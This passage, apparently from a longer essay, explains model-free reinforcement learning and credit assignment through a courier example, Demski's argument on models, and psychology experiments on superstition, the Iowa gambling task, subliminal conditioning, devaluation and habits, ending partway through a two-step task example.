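The best-known experiment on useless gestures is a much older one by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1948), described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He kept eight pigeons at 75% of their normal weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed behaviour so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting it. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

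Skinner proposed that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food appears, which makes it likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrives. One pigeon developed a sideways hop. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before nearly stopping. The hop returned when he resumed the food. He then extinguished it again, and when the food resumed, the bird began walking about the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

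Skinner wrote that the bird behaves as if its actions caused the food, and compared this to card players' rituals for changing their luck. Staddon later complained that this "as-if" account persuaded readers by inviting them to empathise with the pigeon. Under the Cross rule, a learner can acquire a fixed ritual without representing any cause, but this does not establish whether Skinner's pigeons acquired theirs that way.

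If chance pairings with food reinforce behaviour, the behaviour that most often coincides with food should last, and different birds should develop different rituals. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, found that both predictions failed. They gave four pigeons food on a timer, every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while an observer logged sixteen kinds of behaviour. Early in each interval, the birds circled, flapped or pecked at the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Late in the interval, all four came to peck the wall around the food opening.

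Three of the four birds at first spent most of their time with their heads in the opening, so they were most often doing this when food arrived. Yet they abruptly switched to pecking. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier ones. Pigeons peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag saw the pecking as a natural feeding response that had begun to appear in anticipation of food, though they didn't think this explained every case.

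In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) used Skinner's schedule of five seconds of food every 15 seconds. Their first four pigeons behaved almost identically, often circling away after a meal and then bobbing, stepping and bumping along the hopper wall. The pattern appeared within the first two sessions, and none of the birds pecked the wall. Many of the rituals Skinner described looked like fragments of this shared pattern. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of a large chamber's floor, the birds circled it instead, much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground.

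The pigeons are poor evidence that useless actions drift by chance. The martingale result assumes that only reward changes the probabilities, but a hungry pigeon already has strong tendencies about what to do around food. Skinner's hopping bird is the best evidence for chance because it took up a different response after the second extinction, but a hungry pigeon might well walk about anyway.

### Demski's argument

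Comparing many mornings separates the bridge from the tap, but only if the mornings are comparable. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that "model-free" learning always relies on assumptions like this, and that such assumptions amount to models.

Many agents learn in a simulator, where they can try a policy thousands of times. Demski calls this "100% cheating", because the learning depends on already having a good model of the environment. Most methods also divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assume that the rewards in one episode don't depend on actions in another. The courier's trips are such episodes. If he forgets to refuel on Monday and is late on Tuesday as a result, an update that treats each day separately will never penalize the failure to refuel.

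Other methods need the world to keep returning to the same situations, which is roughly what ergodicity means. Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a learner that tries every possible policy for longer and longer, and spends a growing share of its time on the best one so far. This works only if the effects of earlier trials wear off. Schmidhuber also proposed a learner that chooses when to evaluate its policy, and undoes recent changes if its recent average reward is below its lifetime average. It needs neither episodes nor recurrence, but if rewards steadily decline whatever it does, it will undo everything it learns.

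An actor-critic agent also doesn't need episodes, but its critic has to learn to predict future reward. Demski accepts that the critic doesn't predict what the agent will see, but he thinks it is still somewhat like a model.

These examples reflect what Demski calls the gradient gap. A learner that predicts can tell from the outcome which way to adjust. If the courier forecasts an 80% chance of being on time and arrives late, he knows to lower the forecast. A learner that acts doesn't get this information. After a late trip over the bridge, the courier doesn't know which of his actions was to blame, or whether the tunnel would have been any better. Demski conjectured that learning to act has to get its direction of improvement from something that learns to predict, such as a critic. He made an exception for evolution, where a genome's reproductive success is itself the gradient. Because that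 method requires the animal to die, it can't learn that way within its own lifetime.

Readers of an earlier version of the essay offered Demski policy gradient as a counterexample, since it credits each reward to every action that came before it and needs neither a critic nor a baseline. Demski compares this to paying a chief executive a fraction of the quarter's earnings without knowing whether the executive deserves it. Many of the payments are mistakes, but the mistakes should eventually cancel out. He conceded that policy gradient follows the gradient without being able to calculate it, but replied that the cancelling produces a lot of noise and seems to require the agent to face the same situation over and over. In real life, he thought, that could take longer than the universe will last. He labelled the whole essay "slightly crazy" and was unsure which assumptions the theorem requires.

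Demski's slogan, "Model-Free Learning Requires Models", is too strong if a model means a world model that the agent itself can consult. The courier's job is similar from one morning to the next, and he benefits from that similarity whether or not he represents it. Likewise, a simulator may embody its designer's knowledge without giving the agent any way to predict what an action will do. But Demski is right that a learner without a model depends on the world being repetitive in the right way.

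Demski also asked whether there could be a model-free counterpart to AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that weighs every computable model of its environment and plans with them. Kim and Lee (2026) have since constructed one in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, uses its whole history to predict the total reward that would follow each possible action over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally a random one. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead. Kim and Lee proved that in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance in a very general class of environments, without dividing its experience into episodes. Its performance is compared with the best achievable from its current situation, so an early mistake that it can't undo doesn't count against it.

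AIQI shows that a very general learner doesn't need a world model. It also fits Demski's account of the gradient gap, because it learns to act by learning to predict. But it must include the correct predictor among its candidates from the start, which is a kind of assumption he wanted to avoid. A weaker form of his argument still holds, which is that a learner without a world model needs either a prediction of reward or enough repetition for its mistakes to cancel. A courier who stores only a probability has to rely on repetition.

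### What better credit requires the agent to know

A baseline adds only an estimate of how mornings usually turn out, but that is enough to reduce the drift. If the reward is 1 every morning and the REINFORCE courier's baseline has settled at 1, the difference between reward and baseline is always 0 and the tap stops drifting. If he is on time on 80% of mornings and his baseline is 0.8, some drift remains, but the variance of each random step is a fifth of what it was without a baseline.

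The level of the baseline also affects how readily the agent commits to an action. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares a lower and a higher baseline that produce equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, the agent tends to commit to whatever it happened to do, because more outcomes count as successes, while the higher one tends to make it try something else. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline can ensure that the agent ends up with the best policy when it is trained with a variant called natural policy gradient.

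A critic adds an estimate of how good each situation is, but it misleads the agent when different situations look the same. Suppose the courier can pick up a toll tag at the depot, and the road to the bridge looks the same with or without it. The critic gives the road a single value, so picking up the tag earns no more credit than leaving it behind. When the barrier stays shut, the blame goes to whatever he did just before. An eligibility trace would carry some of that blame back to his choice at the depot, along with noise from everything else on the drive.

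A courier might also want to separate skill from luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this with baselines that take later events into account. If it snowed, the courier compares his arrival time with what he would expect on a snowy morning, so he doesn't blame the bridge for a delay the snow caused. He needs to know which outside events affected the reward, but this information must not reveal his own action. If the baseline also reflected that he had paid the bridge toll, it would already include the bridge's effect on his arrival time, and he would get no credit for choosing the bridge.

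Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the usual prediction round. Their agent learns how likely it is, given the outcome, that it had taken a particular action, and compares this with how often it takes that action anyway. Suppose the courier takes each route half the time. He is then on time on 65% of mornings, and 61.5% of those punctual mornings are bridge mornings. In one version of the method, the credit for an action is the reward times 1 minus the ratio of its usual probability to its probability in hindsight:

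- punctual bridge trip: 1 − 0.5/0.615 ≈ 0.19
- punctual tunnel trip: 1 − 0.5/0.385 ≈ −0.30
- tap on the dashboard: 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0

A punctual tunnel trip counts against the tunnel because punctuality is more typical of the bridge. The tap gets exactly zero credit every morning, so its probability no longer drifts. In practice, the agent has to estimate the hindsight probabilities from experience, and the tap will get some credit by mistake until those estimates are accurate.

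By then the courier has learned something close to a world model. By Bayes' rule, a route's hindsight probability divided by its usual probability equals the chance of being on time by that route divided by the overall chance of being on time. For the bridge, the ratio is 0.615/0.5 = 1.23. If he also knows that he is on time on 65% of mornings, he can multiply 1.23 by 0.65 to get 0.8, the chance of arriving on time by the bridge.

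## Whether people choose well before they can say why

The courier who prefers the bridge without believing it is better is invented, and real people may never be in quite his position. Someone who has learned from reward may always be able to say which option is better, if the question is clear enough. Psychologists have looked for two gaps, one between acting well and knowing that the action works, and one between knowing that it works and knowing why.

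### The Iowa gambling task

Much of the evidence on whether people act well before they know what works comes from a card game called the Iowa gambling task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to finish with as much as possible. Every card in decks A and B wins $100, and every card in decks C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Because of the penalties, A and B lose an average of $25 a card, while C and D gain an average of $25. The game ends after 100 cards, which the players don't know in advance. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the first ten cards of each deck:

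| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, between $150 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250, on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250, on the tenth card | +$250 |

Deck B looks excellent until its ninth card, but a player could still learn to avoid it from cached values alone. With the delta rule and a step size of 0.1, deck B's value rises from $0 to $57 over the first eight cards, then falls to −$64 on the ninth. Deck D's value reaches $31 after nine cards and falls only to $8 on the tenth. The player would then prefer deck D without needing to remember any individual cards.

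Antoine Bechara and his colleagues at the University of Iowa interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, just before each choice. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported that healthy players began to make good choices before they realised which strategy worked best. The players also began to sweat more before risky choices when they could not yet say which choices were risky.

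The researchers divided the game into periods by what players could say about it. The pre-hunch period, in which players had incurred some penalties but had no idea which decks were better, began at about the tenth card on average. By about card 50, players had a hunch that A and B were riskier, and by about card 80 most could explain why. Three in ten healthy players never reached this last "conceptual" period but still chose well.

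Bechara and his colleagues took these results as support for the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that past outcomes leave people with emotional signals, felt in the body or represented in the brain, that steer them away from bad options, sometimes without their noticing. A player in the pre-hunch period would then be much like the courier, tending to choose the better deck without believing it is better. But the original evidence for this period was weak. Maia and McClelland (2004) pointed out in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that the pre-hunch results had not reached statistical significance.

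### What the players could report

Maia and McClelland suspected that the players knew more than they had said. People asked a broad question may leave out whatever they are unsure of, or not think of it. So 20 students played the game with the two original questions, and another 20 played it with a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated every deck, named the one they would choose if they had to stick with it, and estimated its average result. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were. A player who knew deck B well would report a $100 win on every card and one penalty of $1,250 in ten cards, an average of 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25 a card.

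Maia and McClelland distinguished three levels of knowledge. At Level 0, a player can report nothing that favours one of the two best decks. At Level 1, the player can say that one of them is better but can't describe outcomes that would justify the preference. At Level 2, the player can do both. A cached value would be enough for Level 1 if the player could consult and report it, but Level 2 requires at least a small world model, because the player has to know what tends to follow a choice from each deck.

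Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far. Early in the game, decks A and B have paid better, so a player who picks them is responding sensibly to experience.

Each time the researchers questioned them, most players showed knowledge of a good deck on every measure, and their answers favoured the good decks more reliably than their choices did. Players who chose well also gave the highest rating to one of the two best decks, with four exceptions over the whole game. Two came from a player who seemed to be choosing at random, and the other two at cards 20 and 30, when people were still trying things out. Only one other player ever chose well and rated the decks correctly while getting all the numbers wrong, and she could say what was wrong with the bad decks.

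A player who rated the decks at random would put one of the two best on top half the time, so the fact that most players passed early on is not very impressive. The near-unanimity among those who chose well is much harder to explain by luck. The questionnaire does not seem to have changed the players' choices much, though it might have taught them something. According to Chiu and colleagues, the questionnaire group took 63.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks and the other group took 58.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

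Maia and McClelland did not claim that this knowledge caused the choices. People might use the same memories to answer a question and to pick a card, without any conscious step between the memory and the choice. The game makes conscious reasoning unusually easy, since players can take their time, the outcomes are plain numbers and each deck is fairly consistent. Maia and McClelland accepted that in other tasks people can perform better than their own explanations would predict.

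### The reply from Iowa and later tests

In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis depended on players having an emotional signal, conscious or not, and had never depended on their being ignorant. Their main evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Several of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. They never developed the skin response that healthy players showed before a bad choice.

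These patients knew which deck was better but were not disposed to choose it, the reverse of the courier's condition. Their case shows that such knowledge is not always enough to make someone choose the better deck, but it is not evidence that anyone can choose well without that knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the patients lacked an emotional signal. Maia and McClelland suggested that they instead had trouble abandoning decks that had started well. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that A and B no longer had this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answered that their patients did leave a bad deck after a loss, but came back to it sooner and more often than other people. One analysis found that the patients' choices depended mostly on the latest outcome. They behaved like a delta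 rule with a very large step size, so that a few $100 wins could cancel the effect of a $1,250 loss.

The skin responses may reflect how much a deck's results vary rather than whether the deck is bad. Decks A and B have both the worst results and the most variable ones. In an experiment cited by Maia and McClelland, Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks' results varied most. Players then had stronger skin responses before choosing from the good decks, even though they preferred those decks.

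Maia and McClelland had not measured skin responses, so a bodily signal could still have come before the knowledge they found. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tested this with 32 people who played for real money. Half got the broad questions and half the detailed ones. Most could identify the better decks after about 40 cards. Before players showed this knowledge, good choices did not reliably outnumber bad ones, and skin responses before a choice did not reliably differ between decks. Once players showed it, they clearly preferred the good decks. The five who never showed it kept choosing at close to chance.

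With so few players, small early differences could have gone undetected. When knowledge appeared also depended heavily on the scoring. In the group with broad questions, players reached a hunch at card 43 on average if one correct answer was enough. If they had to keep giving correct answers from then on, half never reached one, and the rest reached it at card 73 on average. The order of events that Fernie and Tunney report is plausible, but a different scoring rule could change it.

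Many of Fernie and Tunney's players estimated at the end that the bad decks made money and the good ones lost it, although as a group they had rated the good decks higher. Fernie and Tunney thought that some players might have misunderstood the questions about amounts. If the players did understand them, they could tell which decks were better without being able to say accurately how much the decks won or lost.

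Betting, one of the tests suggested for the courier, may be a better test of belief. Fernie and Tunney describe an experiment by Persaud and colleagues in which players wagered on their own choices. Players who answered detailed questions began to bet well much earlier than those who answered broad ones, but both groups began to prefer the good decks at about the same time. Good choices may therefore not depend on the knowledge that players use to bet. Poor betting does not prove ignorance, though, because a cautious player may bet little on a deck she believes is good.

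Another problem with the game is that healthy players are not especially good at it. When Chiu and colleagues counted the cards in Maia and McClelland's data, they found that players in the questionnaire group took an average of 22 cards from deck B and only 14.5 from deck A, although both decks lose the same amount in the long run. In the group with broad questions, deck B was about as popular as either good deck. Chiu and colleagues concluded that people are drawn to decks that win often, and that neither hidden emotion nor conscious knowledge gives them much foresight. That goes a little too far, since the totals include the early cards, when deck B had been the best. Still, the counts mean that both sides were trying to explain a fairly modest success.

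Patients with amnesia provide some evidence that people can learn to choose better without remembering what the decks paid. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, review studies in which some patients with profound amnesia learned the game through experiences they could not recall, as HM did with mirror drawing. Other amnesic patients failed to learn a version with a longer delay between choice and result. Turnbull and colleagues also note that healthy players can say how much they like each deck after only 20 cards. The paper describes this as a gut feeling, so a patient who cannot remember any cards might have it too.

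### Learning from symbols that nobody saw

Researchers can also rule out a belief by hiding what it would be about. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) flashed an abstract symbol on a screen for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a masking image before and after it. Participants then chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and did neither after a third. Since the participants couldn't see the symbols, the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

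By the end, the 20 participants were responding correctly 63% of the time, and they won £7.50 on average. Yet when asked whether two masked symbols looked different, they were right only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers also fitted a Q-learning model to the choices, and its cached values and prediction errors matched activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to reward. If the participants really saw nothing, reward improved their choices even though they had no beliefs about which symbol was which.

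The researchers had excluded two more people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had won unusually large amounts, which already hinted that glimpses might matter. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that participants learned from hidden symbols, but only when they were paying attention to where the symbol appeared.

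*Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) checked on every trial whether people had glimpsed the symbol. The researchers adjusted the display time for each person and asked after every response whether the symbol had been symmetrical, and whether the person had some confidence in their answer or was only guessing. They set aside the 17% of trials on which people were both correct and confident, and left out nine people who had seen too much. They found no learning among the remaining 27. The heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win, and it did so when people had seen the symbol, but not when they hadn't.

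Other experiments with strict checks have had similar results. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) reported evidence that this kind of learning requires awareness in humans. *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) linked learning to how well people could tell the symbols apart. These studies make the positive result of 2008 look doubtful.

But these results are weaker evidence about the courier than they might seem. A symbol that is faint enough to escape notice may also be too faint for the brain to learn from by any method. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, found that people did not respond correctly to hidden symbols even when they had already learned what the symbols meant. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental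 behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, found the same for extensively practised responses. Hiding a symbol therefore seems to stop people from using what they have already learned, as well as from learning anything new. The courier can see the depot gate but lacks a belief about the routes, and experiments that hide the symbol, which corresponds to the gate, can't settle whether he needs that belief.

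### The wheel experiment

In the card game, there is little to understand beyond what each deck pays. A mechanical device is a better test of whether people know why something works, because physics explains why one design works better than another. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of such a test, run in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg.

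Maxime Derex and his colleagues published the original experiment, conducted in Lille, in 2019. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long, and participants could move a weight along each spoke to make the wheel go faster. The experiment had 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and then passed their last two settings, with the speeds, to the next person in the chain. Two properties determine the speed. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre weight that starts high up gives it a push at the beginning.

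The average speed on each person's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour at the start of the chains to 145.7 at the end, about 70% of the possible improvement. The wheel then took about 25 seconds to cover the metre instead of 29, and the best possible wheel would have taken about 23. The participants' understanding of the wheels did not improve. When the researchers showed each participant ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster, the average score was 4.6 out of ten for the first people in the chains and 4.5 for the last.

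In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels did not improve faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both properties. Fifteen got one about how far the weights should be from the hub, 17 got one about the wheel's balance, and 18 got something irrelevant. Those who inherited half of the explanation understood that half better, and the other half worse, than people who inherited only a record of what worked, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

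The participants' test scores, however, were better than guessing from the beginning, and they tended to put the weights in sensible places. They seem to have had some intuitive physics that guided their attempts, even if they could not turn it into a correct theory. This makes them quite unlike a pure model-free learner. The chains show that people can keep improving a device while their understanding of it does not improve.

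François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon doubted that understanding had stayed the same. One of the three possible answers in the Lille test, that the two wheels would be equally fast, was never correct. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that people who assumed each answer was right equally often would have lost about a third of their points. The Lyon team removed that answer, wrote a longer test of 24 questions and added a comparison group who never used the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) found that understanding now rose along with speed. They concluded that people rely on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave, when they learn from others and improve on what they have learned.

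Högberg and colleagues ran the Gothenburg version with 90 people. The wheels got faster again, but scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. Participants' written theories did improve over the first four people in the chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the Lille test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones.

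These replies suggest that people may have learned something about why the wheels were fast, but they don't show that this understanding made the wheels faster. People later in a chain inherited better wheels, which may have made it easier to see what mattered, and in Gothenburg they also inherited the previous person's theory. Speed and understanding could therefore rise together even if the wheels improved before people understood why.

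Not knowing why a method works is mainly a problem when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses Joseph Henrich's example of people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by following steps handed down over generations. They don't know what each step is for, and they don't need to while everything stays the same. But if they run out of a usual material or have to use a different tool, they can't easily tell which changes are safe.

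### Which gap the evidence supports

There is good evidence that people can know that something works without knowing why. The wheel builders in Lille knew which of the settings they inherited were fast because they could read the speed of each one, but their explanations were mostly partial or wrong. Researchers still dispute how far understanding lags behind success, and the gap probably varies with the task and the test.

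The evidence that people act well without knowing that the action works is much weaker. In the card game, healthy adults who choose well can nearly always pick out a good deck when asked directly, and learning from hidden symbols has largely disappeared under strict checks. The results from the betting experiment and the patients with amnesia suggest that people may still act well without this knowledge, but neither rules out that they had a feeling that one deck was better.

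The courier may therefore be unusual in having no opinion about the bridge. People who know which option they prefer could still have learned that preference in a model-free way, rather than by reasoning. A player who updates a deck's cached value after each card, and can consult that value when asked, would rate the decks correctly without being able to say what was in them.

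## What happens to a learned habit when the goal changes

A card player who rates the decks correctly may be consulting a cached value or predicting what the next card will pay. While the game stays the same, both methods lead her to the same deck. They can lead to different choices once the outcome loses its value to her. In a devaluation experiment, a psychologist trains an animal to work for a reward, makes that reward worthless to it, and then checks whether it keeps working.

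Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers a food pellet nine times in ten. If a pellet is worth 1 to the rat, a press is worth 0.9. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after it has eaten some pellets away from the lever, so that it no longer wants them. What it does when it next meets the lever depends on how it values a press:

- With model-based choice, the rat multiplies the chance of a pellet by what a pellet is now worth. The result is 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it stops at once.
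- With a cached value, a press is still worth 0.9, because the number includes no record of pellets. If the step size is 0.1, each unrewarded press removes a tenth of the value, leaving 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 0.48 and then 0.43. The rat has to press seven times before the value falls below half of what it was.

Experimenters deliver no food during the test, because a rat that ate the pellets could learn from the test itself that pressing leads to something it dislikes. But going without food also lowers the cached value of pressing for rats that still like the pellets, so experimenters compare rats that have come to dislike the food with rats that have not. If both groups press equally often, the pressing doesn't depend on the food's current value, and psychologists call it a habit. They call it goal-directed if the rats that dislike the food press less.

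A rat that learned by the Cross rule would be more stubborn than either, since an unrewarded press leaves its probability of pressing unchanged.

### Rats at the lever

The classic version of this test is in Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food for free. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food. In two experiments, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. The free food served as a control, because if the treatment had just put the rats off eating or moving about, both groups would have slowed down equally. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

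These rats had learned more than Thorndike's law of effect allows. Under that law, a change in the food should have made no difference until the rats pressed again and found the food less rewarding.

Thorndike's law predicts behavior better after long practice. When experimenters trained rats for much longer on the same lever, the rats kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) discusses this result alongside several others that complicate it. Rats that could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another still responded to devaluation after extensive training. Putting the head into the food tray, the last action before the meal, also remained sensitive to devaluation, though the evidence for this is thinner.

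Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals, learn to press almost normally but do not form the habit, however long they train. After damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, even briefly trained rats keep working for food they dislike. Since habitual and goal-directed behaviour can each occur without the other, the rat probably has two ways of choosing what to do, and practice affects which one it uses.

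Practice itself may not be what produces a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that an overtrained rat forms a habit because it no longer experiences a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. If it always presses at about the same rate, it never finds out what happens when it slows down. In support, he pointed out that even brief training can produce a habit if pressing more brings little extra food.

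### How control passes from one system to the other

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has two systems for estimating the value of an action, one that stores cached values and one that searches through a learned world model. Each system also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, expressed as a variance. The brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if it is the lower of the two. Suppose the search values a lever press at 0.6 with a variance of 0.02, and the cache values it at 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. The rat then acts on 0.8, but it would act on 0.6 if the variances were swapped.

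Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds. If the rat knows that each press of a lever has exactly a one-half chance of producing a reward, the lever's value is certain.

Early in training, the search gives more certain estimates than the cache because it uses experience better. Once the rat learns that the tray contains food, the search immediately includes this in the value of the lever press that leads to the tray. The cache has to pass the value back from step to step, as Q-learning does, so its early estimates are poor. But searching takes a lot of work and is prone to error, and Daw and colleagues assumed that every further step of the search adds some noise. Reading a stored number adds hardly any. After enough training, the cache's estimate of the lever press is good, while the search still has to work through two steps to reach the food. The cache then controls the rat's behavior,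 and the rat stops responding to devaluation.

The same assumptions account for the two exceptions. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so the search stays accurate enough to keep control. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each action. Both systems also gradually discount old experience, in case the task has changed, so the cache never has enough recent evidence about either action to become as accurate as the search. In simulations of up to 100 rewarded trials, the model reproduced all of these patterns.

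Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the pattern of the results, not to match the rats' actual rates of pressing. Their explanation depends heavily on the noise they assume in the search, because without it the search would make better use of experience and have no disadvantage. Their model also treats each press as a separate trial, so it leaves out the link between the rate of pressing and the rate of food, which Dickinson thought decisive.

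The account explains why an animal would have habits. Both systems pursue the same reward, whereas economists have often described impulse as something that interferes with a more rational part of the mind. Relying on the cache is sensible when a stored number is likely to be more accurate than a fresh calculation. A courier who has crossed the river a thousand times may well do better by turning towards the bridge out of habit than by trying to work out the traffic at the gate. He does worse when the goal changes and he keeps relying on a stored number that no longer applies.

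### The search for the same habits in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to turn people's actions into habits by training them for longer. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported an apparent success. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days did not.

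de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, which made the pedal for that side pointless. The extra practice did not make students any more likely to go on pressing it.

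Two of the five experiments repeated Tricomi's own task. In the second of these, people who trained for one day averaged about 2,100 key presses, and those who trained for three days averaged about 11,400. The two groups cut back equally on the snack they had just filled up on. In a further test under time pressure, participants saw the signal for each snack 27 times. They pressed about 22 times for the snack they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

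de Wit and colleagues suggested several reasons why people might differ from rats. Three days may be too short, since one diary study found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254. People may also form the habit but easily override it when they have time to think. And most of the tasks gave people two responses and two outcomes, which is the arrangement that keeps rats goal-directed. Even the instructions could matter. In the failed repetitions, the researchers reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, whereas Tricomi's three-day group had heard this only on the first day.

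Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, one of them at several sites, also found no effect of longer training. Many participants in both the short- and long-training groups kept pressing for the snack they were full of. The researchers concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a more mundane explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it immediately, and some may have been saving it for later or pressing out of boredom. So the researchers used money instead of food and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly cut back on the costly outcome. They included 77% of those who had trained for three days but only 56% of those who had trained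 for one, whereas a growing habit should have made people less likely to cut back after more training. People who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, and some had apparently misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed data from the two earlier attempts, they again found that people for whom devaluation had worked badly were more likely to keep pressing.

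The correlation between effective devaluation and changed behaviour was only 0.32 in the new experiment, so it leaves much of the continued pressing unexplained. But it is enough to undermine the claim that one day of training had created habits, because a devaluation test is informative only if the outcome has actually become worthless to the participant.

Researchers have had more success eliciting old habits when they give people less time to think. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people gave the old, practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but answered correctly when they had longer to prepare.

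A habit can also slow people down even when they choose correctly. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026), participants fed cookies to two aliens over three days. Feeding a cookie to the alien that preferred it earned gold or a diamond worth 100 points, while feeding it to the wrong alien earned a coin worth 5. Some cookies came up 3.5 times as often as others during the first two days. When the researchers then announced that one of the valuable rewards, such as gold, was worth nothing, participants had to switch to the answer that earned the coin. They had answered faster for the frequent cookies during training, but switching away from the practised answer now slowed them more for those cookies than for the others. They were also more likely to fail to switch for the frequent cookies.

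This experiment is decent evidence that practice leaves people with a tendency they must overcome when the goal changes. It doesn't establish whether that tendency comes from a cached value, and some researchers hold that habits contain no values at all. The people in the experiment mostly overrode the tendency, which fits the suggestion that habits in earlier experiments were present but hidden.

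### The two-step task

The two-step task tests after every trial whether a person is using a model, so it gives an experimenter hundreds of chances to see how the person is choosing, while devaluation gives only one brief chance with an animal or person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave the task to 17 people, for 201 trials each, in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*.

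On each trial, the player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The more likely result is called a common transition, and the less likely one a rare transition. The player then chooses between two options on the coloured screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

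The revealing trials are those on which the player chooses A, lands on blue by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits the win to A and becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based player reasons that blue has turned out to be good and that B is the better way to get there. If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.1, then

- A gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
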